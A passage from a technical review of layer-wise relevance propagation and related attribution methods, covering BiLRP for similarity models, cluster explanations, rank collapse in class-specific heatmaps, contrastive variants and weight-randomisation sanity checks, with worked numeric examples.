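High scores are better for adding and low scores for removing. GNNExplainer, an earlier method, uses optimisation to search for the edges that matter most. It did better than GNN-LRP at adding words to sentences, so Schnake and colleagues slightly overstate their results when they call GNN-LRP systematically the best method in their benchmark.

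The table also separates the effect of using walks from that of the propagation rule. On sentences, walks with $\gamma = 0$ beat node relevances from LRP, which makes sense because the sentiment of "not good" depends on both words together. On VGG-16 the order is reversed, so a good rule helped more on this deeper network than the extra detail from walks.

### Similarity between two inputs

Search engines and face recognition systems often compare two inputs by running both through the same network and multiplying the results. If $\phi(x)$ is the list of $h$ activations that the network computes for an input, called its embedding, the similarity is the dot product

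$$y(x, x') = \sum_{m=1}^{h} \phi_m(x)\,\phi_m(x').$$

*Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2020) explains the similarity score for two inputs by assigning relevance to pairs of features, one from each input. It uses pairs because a feature in one input, such as an eye in a photograph, can raise the score only if something in the other input matches it. The method, BiLRP, follows from a second-order version of deep Taylor decomposition, in which the terms for single features vanish and only those for pairs remain.

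Propagating relevance from pairs of neurons to pairs of neurons would take too much memory, since a layer with 10,000 neurons has 100 million pairs. Eberle and colleagues prove that the result is the same if one runs ordinary LRP for each entry of the embedding, separately on the two inputs, and multiplies at the end:

$$R_{ii'} = \sum_{m=1}^{h} R_i(\phi_m, x)\; R_{i'}(\phi_m, x').$$

This takes $2h$ runs of LRP. VGG-16 produces 8,192 activations for a 128-by-128-pixel picture, which is still too many, so these were first projected onto 100 random directions.

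The hidden layer of the small network from the first section can serve as an embedding. Comparing the input (1, 2) with itself gives $1 \times 1 + 1 \times 1 = 2$. Under LRP-0, $h_1$ splits into 2 and −1, and $h_2$ into −1 and 2. The pair of $x_1$ with itself gets $2 \times 2 + (-1)\times(-1) = 5$, and the pair of $x_1$ with $x_2$ gets $2\times(-1) + (-1)\times 2 = -4$. Other values of $\gamma$ give:

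| Rule | $x_1$ with $x_1$ | $x_2$ with $x_2$ | Each mixed pair | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 5 | 5 | −4 | 2 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | 1.89 | 1.89 | −0.89 | 2 |
| z+ rule | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

There are two mixed pairs, so every row sums to the score, as Eberle and colleagues prove for any ReLU network without biases. Choosing between the rows therefore requires other evidence.

BiLRP was tested on an artificial task. A hand-written program counted the matches between two random sequences of six digits, and a neural network learned to reproduce the count almost perfectly. The explanation should therefore connect only the matching digits. Multiplying second derivatives by the inputs, which is equivalent to BiLRP with $\gamma = 0$, came fairly close but added spurious negative connections. BiLRP with $\gamma = 0.09$ reduced these and gave the most accurate explanation. Larger values of $\gamma$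 were less accurate.

Eberle and colleagues argue that the program and the network should have the same explanation because they compute the same function. This assumes implementation invariance, which LRP does not satisfy in general. Still, an explanation that links non-matching digits would be hard to defend here, because changing them to other non-matching digits does not change the count.

In the most convincing experiment, Eberle and colleagues made heatmaps of the similarity between pairs of faces at two layers of VGG-16. Similarity at the last feature layer depended on little more than the eyes or nose, while similarity at a middle layer drew on much more of the face. They suspected that the last layer had discarded information that other tasks need. They tested this without heatmaps, by training simple classifiers to recognise 605 people from each layer's activations. Accuracy was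 62% with the middle layer and 19% with the last.

*Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) describes a 2024 extension of BiLRP to text models and an alternative method that averages gradients between a reference and the input before multiplying. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) used BiLRP to find shortcuts in models trained without labels.

### Clusters and anomalies as networks

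The k-means algorithm groups unlabeled data into clusters. It represents each cluster by a centroid, the average of its members, and assigns a new point to the cluster with the nearest centroid. K-means has no neurons for LRP to propagate through. Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues (2019), in *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks*, solved this by rewriting k-means as a small neural network that gives exactly the same assignments.

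Let $o_k = \lVert x - \mu_k \rVert^2$ be the squared distance from the point $x$ to centroid $\mu_k$. A soft version of k-means gives cluster $c$ the probability

$$P_c = \frac{e^{-\beta o_c}}{\sum_k e^{-\beta o_k}},$$

where a large $\beta$ makes the assignment sharper. The evidence for the cluster is the log-odds, $f_c = \log\big(P_c/(1 - P_c)\big)$. The denominators of $P_c$ and $1 - P_c$ are equal and cancel, which leaves

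$$f_c = -\log \sum_{k \neq c} e^{-\beta (o_k - o_c)}.$$

For large $\beta$ this is close to $\beta$ times the smallest of the differences $o_k - o_c$. In other words, the evidence for a cluster depends mainly on its nearest competitor. Each difference is linear in $x$, because $\lVert x \rVert^2$ appears in both distances and drops out:

$$h_k = o_k - o_c = 2(\mu_c - \mu_k)^\top x + \lVert \mu_k \rVert^2 - \lVert \mu_c \rVert^2.$$

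K-means can be rewritten, without retraining, as a layer of linear neurons, one per competing cluster, followed by a neuron that takes a soft minimum. *Identifying Dominant Industrial Sectors in Market States of the S&P 500* (2022), which applies the method to share prices, notes that each such network compares one cluster with the rest, so explaining all the clusters requires one network for each.

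On the way back, the soft minimum passes relevance to competitor $k$ in proportion to $e^{-\beta h_k}$, so most goes to the nearest one. The linear neurons then need a root point, and Kauffmann and colleagues acknowledge that there is "a vast choice". Suppose the point is (1, 2), its own centroid is (1, 3) and the only competitor is (4, 2). The squared distances are 1 and 9, so with $\beta = 1$ the evidence is 8. The neuron computes $-6x_1 + 2x_2 + 10$, and three possible roots give:

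| Root | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin, with the bias as an extra input | −6 | 4 | 10 |
| Midpoint between the centroids | 9 | −1 | 0 |
| Nearest root | 7.2 | 0.8 | 0 |

The first row is LRP-0, the simplest of Kauffmann and colleagues' rules. It counts $x_1$ as evidence against the cluster, although $x_1$ equals the centroid's value. The midpoint gives a more sensible answer here. In the first coordinate, the point is 3 units from the competitor and 0 from its own centroid, which gives $9 - 0 = 9$. In the second, it is 0 units from the competitor and 1 from its own centroid, which gives $0 - 1 = -1$. All three rows sum to 8. Kauffmann and colleagues also offer the z+ and zB rules, whose roots are nearer to the data than the origin is.

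They tested the method on MNIST, with one cluster per digit, by replacing the most relevant pixels and measuring how fast the evidence fell. It did better than squared gradients and gradient times input, but worse than integrated gradients and another method, both of which started from an optimised reference image on the cluster's boundary. The replacement pixels came from that same image, which favoured those two methods, and finding the image takes much more computation. The result supports the method as a fast option but doesn't show which of the slower ones is more faithful.

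More flexible versions of k-means use a Gaussian function to measure similarity to individual data points. Kauffmann and colleagues give two networks for these versions. The smaller one starts with squared distances. The larger one has a linear neuron for every pair of points from different clusters, so its first layer grows with the square of the cluster size. They prefer the larger one because it resembles the network for standard k-means and allows a more detailed explanation. Both networks compute the same function, but LRP can produce different heatmaps for them, so the explanation can depend on which network is used.

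The approach had started with anomaly detection. A one-class support vector machine stores typical data points $u_j$ with weights $\alpha_j$ and scores a new point by its total similarity to them, $\sum_j \alpha_j e^{-\gamma \lVert x - u_j \rVert^2}$, where $\gamma$ here sets the width of the Gaussian. *Towards Explaining Anomalies* (2018) found that typical and anomalous points need different networks. A point is typical if it is similar to at least one stored point, which corresponds to a maximum over similarities, and anomalous only if it is far from all of them, a minimum over distances. Taking the negative logarithm of the total similarity gives a soft version of that minimum.

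*Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (2025) extends the rewriting to two-class support vector machines. The first layer of the resulting network has one linear neuron for every pair of stored points from opposite classes, with weights $2(u_i - u_j)$, as in k-means. Each neuron's parameters also include the midpoint of its pair.

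## Heatmaps that barely depend on the class, from 2018

A classifier has a score for every class, so LRP can produce a heatmap for each one. If a photograph contains a zebra and an elephant, the heatmap for "zebra" should favour the zebra, but with the z+ rule it often doesn't. In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) found that the heatmaps for "zebra" and "African elephant" were almost the same, with each highlighting both animals.

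They tested three standard ImageNet networks (AlexNet, VGG16 and GoogLeNet), using the zB rule in the first layer and the z+ rule in the layers above it. For each image, they computed a heatmap for each of the three most probable classes, and a fourth for ten classes drawn at random from the hundred most probable. The four heatmaps were nearly identical.

Sixt and colleagues computed z+ heatmaps on VGG-16 for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel", using a picture of a cat and a dog. After both were scaled to values between 0 and 1, the heatmaps differed by only 0.000371 in L1 norm, a measure based on absolute values.

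This went largely unnoticed because pictures in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet usually show one object. In such pictures, a heatmap that marks whatever object is present looks right, and it also does well in removal tests that use only the heatmap for the top class.

### Subtracting the other classes

Gu and colleagues proposed contrastive LRP, which subtracts a second heatmap from the first. Let $R$ be the heatmap for the target class $t$, whose score is $z_t$. The second heatmap, $R_{\text{dual}}$, starts from the same total relevance but spreads it evenly over the other $N-1$ classes. The result is

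$$R_{\text{CLRP}} = \max\big(0,\ R - R_{\text{dual}}\big).$$

In a second version, $R_{\text{dual}}$ starts from the target class with the signs of its last-layer weights reversed, so the z+ rule propagates relevance through the connections that originally lowered the class's score. This version also works for a hidden neuron, which has no competing classes.

On VGG16, contrastive LRP separated the zebras from the elephants, even in a picture with a herd of each. Gu and colleagues also covered a 9 by 9 pixel patch around the most relevant pixel and measured how far the activation for the correct class fell. On AlexNet, the average drop rose from 0.162 with LRP to 0.209 and 0.203 with the two contrastive versions. On VGG16, it rose only from 0.371 to 0.384 and 0.391, and guided backpropagation produced a larger drop than all three, 0.448. Guided backpropagation hardly depends on the class,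 so this test is a poor measure of class specificity.

The even split is a crude choice. With 1,000 classes, the elephant beside the zebra gets 1/999 of the penalty, as does every class that is nowhere in the picture. Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, weight the penalty by probability instead. Their starting relevances are the derivatives of the target's probability $p_t$ with respect to each class score:

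$$R_n = \frac{\partial p_t}{\partial z_n} = \begin{cases} p_t(1 - p_t) & \text{if } n = t,\\ -p_t\,p_n & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose three classes have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. When the first class is the target, the starting relevances are 0.24, −0.18 and −0.06. If the target's score were 6, contrastive LRP would start from 6, −3 and −3. Both sets sum to zero, so neither method conserves the score. Both methods explain the target's lead over the other classes rather than its score.

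LRP messages are fixed fractions of the relevance above them, so a sum of starting relevances gives the same sum of heatmaps. If $H_n$ is the heatmap for a relevance of 1 at class $n$, the softmax-gradient heatmap is therefore

$$p_t(1-p_t)\left(H_t - \sum_{n\neq t}\frac{p_n}{1-p_t}\,H_n\right),$$

with negative values set to zero at the end. The most probable competitor counts most.

Iwana and colleagues tested this on VGG16 with 50,000 images, explaining both the correct class and the second most probable one. For the second class, covering their method's top-ranked patch lowered the probability more than covering any other method's top-ranked patch, at every patch size from 1 to 9 pixels. Covering ordinary LRP's top-ranked patch made the class *more* probable, which suggests that the patch lay on the main object. This is good evidence that the problem affects more than how the heatmaps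 look.

The size of the improvement is harder to judge, because Iwana and colleagues' test measures the same probability that their explanations start from. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025), which examines a later contrastive method, points out that such explanations have an obvious advantage in this kind of test. Iwana and colleagues' method also did poorly when the target filled the whole image or took up little of it, as chocolate sauce did in one example.

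### Rank collapse

Gu and colleagues blamed the ReLU and pooling layers, because relevance can reach only active neurons, and the same neurons are active whichever class we explain. But LRP-0 sends relevance through the same neurons, and its heatmaps do change with the class.

Sixt and colleagues found a different cause in the matrices that carry relevance down. For one image, the z+ rule multiplies the relevances of each layer by a matrix $Z_l^+$, whose entries are the fractions that each upper neuron sends to each lower one. The heatmap is the product

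$$r_0 = Z_1^+ Z_2^+ \cdots Z_n^+\, r_n,$$

where $r_n$ contains the score of the class and zeros elsewhere. Changing the class changes only $r_n$. None of the matrices has a negative entry, and a long product of such matrices tends towards rank one, which means that all its columns point in the same direction.

The matrix $\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$ shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose that every layer multiplies relevance by it, and that one class starts with all its relevance on the first of two neurons and another class with all of it on the second. The two columns of the product are then the heatmaps of the two classes:

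| Layers | Product | Cosine similarity of the columns | Shares for the first class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$ | 0.80 | 67%, 33% |
| 2 | $\begin{pmatrix}5&4\\4&5\end{pmatrix}$ | 0.976 | 56%, 44% |
| 3 | $\begin{pmatrix}14&13\\13&14\end{pmatrix}$ | 0.997 | 52%, 48% |

Cosine similarity is 1 when two columns point in the same direction. (The columns of an actual z+ matrix would sum to 1, but dividing by 3 doesn't change the angles.) A rank-one matrix has the form $c\gamma^\top$, and multiplying it by any vector $v$ gives $(\gamma^\top v)\,c$. The class can then affect only the overall scale and sign of the heatmap, and the scale disappears when software normalises the colours.

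Sixt and colleagues object that contrastive LRP does not fix this collapse and only displays the small difference that remains. In the example, subtracting the second column from the first after three layers gives (1, −1), out of a total relevance of 27. After sixteen layers the difference would still be (1, −1), but the total would be about 43 million, so 32-bit arithmetic could lose the difference in rounding. They make a similar objection to an earlier fix for Excitation Backprop, which introduces negative values only in the last layer. With more fully connected layers below that one, the heatmaps would become insensitive to the class again.

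### What the theorem assumes

The proof follows the widest angle between columns. Let $s_n$ be the smallest cosine similarity between any two columns of the product of the first $n$ matrices, with the columns $v_i$ scaled to length 1. Multiplying by one more non-negative matrix replaces the columns by weighted sums of the old ones. If two of the new columns have non-negative weights $a_i$ and $b_j$, their cosine similarity is at least

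$$\frac{\sum_{i,j} a_i b_j \langle v_i, v_j\rangle}{\big(\sum_i a_i\big)\big(\sum_j b_j\big)} \ \ge\ s_n.$$

The columns therefore lie in a cone, and each further layer keeps them inside it. The rest of the proof shows that, apart from some excluded cases, the cone shrinks to a single direction.

The theorem requires a sequence of matrices of bounded size, without columns of zeros, that approaches a limit. In that limit, no column may be zero and no two columns may be orthogonal. The small network from the first section breaks the last condition. At the input (1, 2), the z+ rule sends all of $h_1$'s relevance to $x_1$ and all of $h_2$'s to $x_2$, so the two columns are orthogonal. The original class has the heatmap (2, 0). A second class with the score $3h_2 - h_1$, which is also 2 at this input, would have the heatmap (0, 2).

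A larger limitation is that the theorem describes an infinite product, while VGG-16 has only sixteen layers with weights, and the proof gives no useful bound for that depth. Sixt and colleagues therefore multiplied random matrices with the layer sizes of VGG-16. Products of the non-negative ones approached rank one exponentially fast, and after seven multiplications their columns were identical up to rounding error.

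The simulation treated every convolution as if it covered a single position. In a real network with such convolutions, relevance stays at its own position, so the collapse happens separately at each position. Larger, overlapping convolutions mix neighbouring positions, but more slowly than a fully connected layer does. Relevance in a convolutional network can therefore lose fine detail about the class while its rough location still depends on the class.

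Non-negative entries are sufficient for collapse but not necessary. Powers of $\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}$ collapse just as fast, onto the direction (1, −1), so the theorem alone can't show that a rule with negative entries is safe.

### Measurements on real networks

To measure the collapse directly, Sixt and colleagues replaced the relevances at an upper layer $k$ with random numbers. They did this twice for the same image, with vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$, and propagated both down to a layer $l$. Their measure, cosine similarity convergence, is

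$$\frac{\langle r_l(v_1),\, r_l(v_2)\rangle}{\lVert r_l(v_1)\rVert\ \lVert r_l(v_2)\rVert},$$

where $r_l(v)$ is the relevance that arrives at layer $l$. A value near 1 means that the starting relevances no longer affect the direction. In convolutional layers they compared the vectors position by position, so even a value of 1 leaves open whether the strength at different positions depends on the class.

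They used VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small CIFAR-10 network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers, with 200 validation images and five random vectors for each. The methods included several versions of LRP, deep Taylor decomposition, Excitation Backprop, PatternAttribution, guided backpropagation, deconvolution and DeepLIFT. All of them except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT reached a similarity of at least 0.99. With the z+ rule, the median was above 0.999999 even for the six-layer network.

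| Rule | Can its matrices have negative entries? | Collapse |
|---|---|---|
| z+ rule | no | among the fastest |
| LRP-αβ, α = 2, β = 1 | yes | yes |
| LRP-αβ, α = 5, β = 4 | yes | weaker on VGG-16, considerable on ResNet-50 |
| PatternAttribution | yes | yes, but slower |
| LRP-0 | yes | no |
| DeepLIFT | yes | no |

The theorem covers only the first row. Sixt and colleagues had no proof for PatternAttribution and relied on measurements from a single set of learned patterns. Guided backpropagation and deconvolution apply a ReLU to the backward signal, so they are not matrix products and fail for a different reason.

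DeepLIFT's heatmaps still depend on the class because the method tracks positive and negative contributions separately but lets each influence the other through negative weights. Sixt and colleagues tested this explanation by removing that influence, and the heatmaps then barely depended on the class. This is stronger evidence than the comparison between methods because the test changes only one thing.

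Two further tests agreed with the measure. The first compared the heatmap for the correct class with the heatmap for a random class, using structural similarity, a score that is 1 for identical images. Methods that collapse scored close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. The second test replaced the network's weights with random ones, starting from the last layer, and the methods split into the same two groups.

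### The alignment account

In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) wanted one explanation that would also cover guided backpropagation. They argue that all these methods discard terms that point away from the input, leaving a sum of the weights of active neurons. That sum resembles the input because a neuron is active when its weights match its input.

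Cosine similarity measures the resemblance between a heatmap $R$ and an input $x$. The first theorem applies to one hidden layer of random neurons whose weight vectors have zero mean and no preferred direction. With enough neurons, the heatmap becomes proportional to the input. The second theorem applies when the relevance arriving at a hidden layer already matches its activations. The heatmap then matches the input better than it would with random relevance. The resemblance can therefore build up from layer to layer, whatever the relevance at the top.

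On VGG16, the match improved as the z+ rule replaced the ordinary gradient in more layers. It was much closer with random weights than with trained weights, which also fit the theorem's conditions less well. The argument also has a gap when applied to the z+ rule. The rule multiplies each neuron's signal by its activation divided by the sum of its positive contributions. Zheng and colleagues drop this factor because heatmaps are normalised before display, but the factor differs between neurons. In the small network at the input (1, 3), it is 0.25 for $h_1$ and 0.67 for $h_2$.

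Their main experiment against rank collapse removed weights instead of randomising them. In a fully connected layer, for example, they kept only 0.25% of the input neurons. The heatmaps changed far more than under randomisation. They read the rank-one account as predicting that no alteration of the upper layers would change the heatmaps. But removing that many weights can produce zero or orthogonal columns, which Sixt and colleagues' theorem excludes, so the experiment shows that collapse has limits without refuting the theorem.

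The two accounts may be compatible for the z+ rule. Rank collapse would explain why the heatmaps of different classes converge on one direction, and alignment would explain why that direction looks like the objects in the picture. In their main experiments, Zheng and colleagues change the weights rather than the class, so the results support this reading only indirectly.

### Several classes in one image

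Grid tests directly check whether a heatmap depends on the class. *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases* (Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues, 2021) uses mosaics of four photographs, two from the target class and two from other classes. The Focus score is the share of positive relevance that falls on the two target photographs, so a heatmap that doesn't depend on the class should score about 0.5.

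They used LRP-ε in the fully connected layers, the z+ rule in the convolutional layers and the zB rule in the first. They compared this mixture with integrated gradients and with Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse heatmap from the last convolutional layer:

| Network and photographs | LRP | Grad-CAM | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, cats and dogs | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
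| VGG16, indoor scenes | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.61 |

The LRP scores seem to contradict Sixt and colleagues partly because the rules differ. When LRP-ε is used near the output and the z+ rule only in the layers below, the class can still determine which positions receive relevance. Sixt and colleagues tested similar mixtures and found that on VGG-16 the upper layers could change the strength of whole regions but not the details within them. A mosaic test doesn't detect this limitation because it measures only whether relevance falls in the right region.

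Sixt and colleagues found that, on ResNet-50, mixing rules did not prevent collapse across the whole image. The good result on ResNet-18 may be partly due to the size of the mosaics. They are 448 by 448 pixels, which leaves 14 by 14 positions in the last layers instead of the usual 7 by 7, so relevance must spread across more positions to reach another photograph.

Arias-Duart and colleagues conclude that integrated gradients ignores the class. But a score near 0.5 can also come from heatmaps that change with the class but are very noisy, and *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* supports the second explanation. On its four-class grids, integrated gradients did poorly at the input. After a wide blur reduced the pixel-level noise in its heatmaps, it located the target better on VGG19 than Grad-CAM did at the last convolutional layer, so they did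 contain information about the class.

The same study found that LRP, again with the z+ rule only in the convolutional layers, located the target best overall. The study's score counts only positive relevance, which favours a rule that follows positive contributions. When LRP-γ replaced the z+ rule, results depended strongly on γ. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) extends the Focus score to negative relevance, which should fall on the photographs of other classes.

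A flaw in the network can also cause a low score. In one mosaic, the heatmap for "peacock" highlighted an iguana's head, which has a round patch similar to the eyespots on peacock feathers. If the network uses that patch as evidence for "peacock", a faithful heatmap should highlight it.

The evidence against the z+ rule is therefore strongest when the rule is used in every layer above the first, as in deep Taylor decomposition. LRP-αβ with α = 2 and β = 1 is also unsafe, though the evidence for this is only empirical. LRP-ε with a small ε should avoid the problem, as LRP-0 does, but its heatmaps are noisy, like the gradient's. LRP-γ lies between LRP-0 and the z+ rule, so it needs checking for each value of γ. An affected heatmap can still show which parts of an image the network responds to, but not why the network scored one class above another. Sixt and colleagues accept that showing those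 parts may be enough for locating signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where nothing in the image competes with the diagnosis.

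## Weight-randomisation tests, 2018 to 2024

If a heatmap explains what a trained network does, it should change when the network loses what it has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this by replacing trained weights with random ones, recomputing the heatmap and measuring its similarity to the original. Many versions of LRP produce heatmaps that change little under this test, but researchers disagree about whether the fault lies with LRP or with the test.

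### The original test

The main version of the test randomises the layer nearest the output, then the top two layers, and so on until no trained weights are left. A second version randomises one layer at a time and keeps the trained weights in the others. Adebayo and colleagues used Inception v3, an ImageNet network that they randomised in 17 steps, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothes.

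They measured similarity in four ways. Two were rank correlations, which compare the order of the pixels when ranked by relevance, one with signed relevances and one with absolute values. The third was structural similarity (SSIM), and the fourth compared the edges in the two heatmaps.

The gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed completely because its heatmaps stayed the same whichever layers were randomised. On an X-ray from a children's bone-age data set, its heatmaps for a trained network and a fully randomised one were practically indistinguishable.

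The result for gradient times input and integrated gradients depended on the measure. The signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The absolute rank correlation stayed much higher, and the bird in one test picture was still recognisable in the attribution maps after several randomisation steps.

The small network from the first section shows how signs can make this difference. Suppose randomisation changes its output weights from 3 and −1 to −3 and 1. The output changes from 2 to −2, and LRP-0 now gives −7 and 5 instead of 7 and −5. Each input now has the opposite role, but the absolute values are the same, so a test that uses absolute values finds no change.

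Multiplying by the input also keeps heatmaps similar after randomisation, because a blank pixel with the value 0 gets zero relevance whatever the weights are. If eight of ten pixels are blank and the other two have relevances of 3 and 1 before randomisation and 1 and 3 afterwards, the rank correlation over all ten pixels is still 0.98, even though the order of those two has reversed.

Adebayo and colleagues did not include LRP in their main experiments. They refer to the equivalence of LRP-ε and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule with gradient times input, and plot MNIST results for both in an appendix. They did not test the z+ rule, LRP-αβ or LRP-γ, so the study contains no direct evidence about the rules that differ most from the gradient.

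### Results for individual rules

Later studies tested more of the rules. Sixt and colleagues included weight randomisation in their work on heatmaps that barely depend on the class. Binder, Weber and colleagues, most of whom had helped to develop LRP, tested several LRP variants on three ImageNet networks in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (2022).

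| Rule | Study | Measure | Effect of randomising from the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | Sixt and colleagues | SSIM | clear change |
| DeepLIFT | Sixt and colleagues | SSIM | clear change |
| z+ rule | Sixt and colleagues | SSIM | little change |
| LRP-αβ, α = 2, β = 1 | Sixt and colleagues | SSIM | little change |
| Several LRP variants | Binder and colleagues | SSIM | less change than for gradient methods |
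| LRP-γ, mixed with other rules | Binder and colleagues | by eye | many outlines remain |

Results for the same rule can differ between studies. LRP-0 passed the test in the study by Sixt and colleagues. But in the 2018 study on Inception v3, heatmaps from gradient times input, which are the same as those from LRP-0 on ReLU networks, still had noticeable structural similarity to the originals after randomisation.

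### Noise lowers the similarity score

Binder and colleagues accept that a heatmap should respond to the weights. They object to treating a larger change as a sign of a better method, and their first reason is noise. For two heatmaps $A$ and $B$, SSIM compares patches at the same position:

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = M\,V, \qquad M = \frac{C_1 + 2\,m_A m_B}{C_1 + m_A^2 + m_B^2}, \qquad V = \frac{C_2 + 2\,c_{AB}}{C_2 + v_A + v_B}.$$

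Here $m$ and $v$ are the mean and variance within a patch, $c_{AB}$ is the covariance, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are positive constants. The factor $M$ is never larger than 1 in absolute value. If the heatmaps are unrelated, $c_{AB}$ is zero and the absolute value of SSIM is at most

$$\frac{C_2}{C_2 + v_A + v_B}.$$

With variances of 1 and $C_2 = 0.01$, this is 0.005. A method that ignored the network and drew new random numbers every time would therefore get an almost perfect score. Binder and colleagues prove similar results for rank correlation and mean squared difference.

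The gradient is deterministic, in that the same network and image always give the same heatmap. But in deep ReLU networks its values resemble noise, so heatmaps from two different sets of weights have little in common.

Their measurements with the squared difference fit this account. They divided each heatmap by the square root of its mean squared value. Two unrelated heatmaps with means near zero then have an average squared difference of about 2, and the gradient and integrated gradients scored close to 2. But a noise-free method whose heatmap changed completely with the weights could also score 2, so the score doesn't show how much of the change is noise.

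The noise argument weakens comparisons between methods whose explanations change by different amounts when the weights are randomised, but a method whose explanations hardly change, such as guided backpropagation, still fails the test.

### What randomisation leaves intact

The second reason is that randomising the upper layers does not change what the lower layers compute, so a faithful heatmap may have to stay partly the same.

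An example from Adebayo and colleagues shows that even random weights can produce a structured heatmap. Their network slides one 3 by 3 filter of random weights $w$ over a grey image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. Away from the border, the derivative with respect to pixel $(i,j)$ is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\,w_{kl},$$

where $a$ is 1 for a neuron that is on and 0 for one that is off. In an even area, all nine neurons around a pixel are in the same state, so the derivative is the same everywhere. Near an edge some are on and others off, which makes the edge visible in the heatmap. Adebayo and colleagues warn that such heatmaps can mislead people, since they look like explanations although the filter has learned nothing. They are still exact gradients of this network, which does treat edges differently.

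Binder and colleagues write a partly randomised network as

$$f(x,\theta) = g\big(\phi(x),\theta\big),$$

where $\phi$ contains the trained lower layers and $g$ the upper layers with random weights $\theta$. If $\phi$ does not respond to an input, no choice of $g$ can make the output depend on it. That input should have zero relevance both before and after randomisation.

They illustrated this on VGG-16 by keeping the weights up to layer 12 and randomising the rest with five seeds. They computed the heatmaps using LRP with the zB rule in the first layer, LRP-γ in the convolutional layers, with γ falling from 1.0 to 0.01 towards the output, and LRP-0 in the fully connected layers. The three images showed a tench (a fish), a golf ball and a church. The outline of the fish, the fingers holding it, the golf ball and the flagstick had positive or negative relevance both before and after randomisation.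 The lake, the grass and bare skin had little relevance both times.

Binder and colleagues then explained the sum of the activations at layer 12, without any of the layers above. The lake and the grass already had low relevance in this explanation, so they concluded that the stable part of the heatmap comes from the lower layers.

This is only moderate evidence, because they judged three images by eye and gave no similarity score. Rank collapse would also make the heatmap depend mainly on the lower layers, so the experiment can't distinguish a stable network from an insensitive rule. The formal argument covers only inputs to which $\phi$ does not respond at all, but the lower layers probably respond weakly to a lake, and new upper layers could amplify that response.

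For inputs that do matter, Binder and colleagues add a probabilistic argument. Suppose that a neuron receives a group $X_L$ of strong activations and a group $X_S$ of weak ones, with every strong activation at least $K$ times as large as any weak one. The new weights are drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the weak group's total is at least as large is at most

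$$\frac12 - \frac1\pi\arctan\!\left(K\sqrt{\frac{|X_L|}{|X_S|}}\right).$$

For $K = 10$ and groups of equal size, this is about 3%. With nine times as many weak activations as strong ones, it is about 9%. Strong activations are therefore likely to dominate under random weights too, and their positions tend to keep large relevances.

The result holds for a single neuron and concerns only the size of a contribution. Since the weights have mean zero, a strong activation is as likely to lower the neuron's weighted sum as to raise it. The argument can therefore explain why absolute heatmaps stay similar, but not why signed ones would. Binder and colleagues say the mismatch is worst with absolute values.

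Their clearest case is ResNet-34, which has skip connections that copy activations past a group of layers and add them to that group's output. When they randomised one convolutional layer near the output, the 1,000 class scores remained strongly correlated with the original scores, and the LRP heatmap hardly changed. They then computed the relevance passing through the skip connection and through the weights separately. The relevance through the skip connection was practically unchanged, while the weaker relevance through the weights changed a lot. The stable heatmap was appropriate because the network's scores had also changed little.

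### Conflict with removal tests

Binder and colleagues also compared the randomisation test with pixel flipping on ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, using 1,000 ImageNet images. For pixel flipping, they replaced the 30 most relevant patches of each image with patches from a blurred copy and recorded the fall in the class probability. Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants did much better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients in pixel flipping, but the order was reversed in the randomisation test.

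They see this as a reason to distrust rankings from randomisation, but it is equally a reason to be careful with removal tests. Guided backpropagation hardly depended on the weights in the 2018 experiments, yet it did well here, perhaps because a method only has to mark the main object to do well in a removal test for the top class.

Binder and colleagues acknowledge the weaknesses of removal tests, but argue that these tests examine the trained network that people use, while randomisation produces a network nobody would use. This is a good reason to prefer removal tests for choosing an explanation method, but it doesn't show that a heatmap is faithful if it is insensitive to randomisation.

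### Task, data and the revised tests

The images and the task can also affect the result. Binder and colleagues cite two 2021 studies on this. Yona and Greenfeld showed that some methods seem to fail because of the task rather than because they are insensitive to the weights. Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that the same method can perform very differently when the model and task change. This could happen, for example, when each image shows a single object on a plain background. A trained network and a random one may then both respond mainly to the object, so their heatmaps will look alike.

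In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the test with two revised versions, which they had presented at a workshop the year before in *Sanity Checks Revisited*.

The first version, Smooth MPRT (model parameter randomisation test), reduces noise in the heatmaps before measuring their similarity. It adds random noise to 50 copies of the input and averages the resulting heatmaps, for both the original and the randomised network. Hedström and colleagues randomised the layers from the bottom up, so that trained lower layers could not keep passing on their features.

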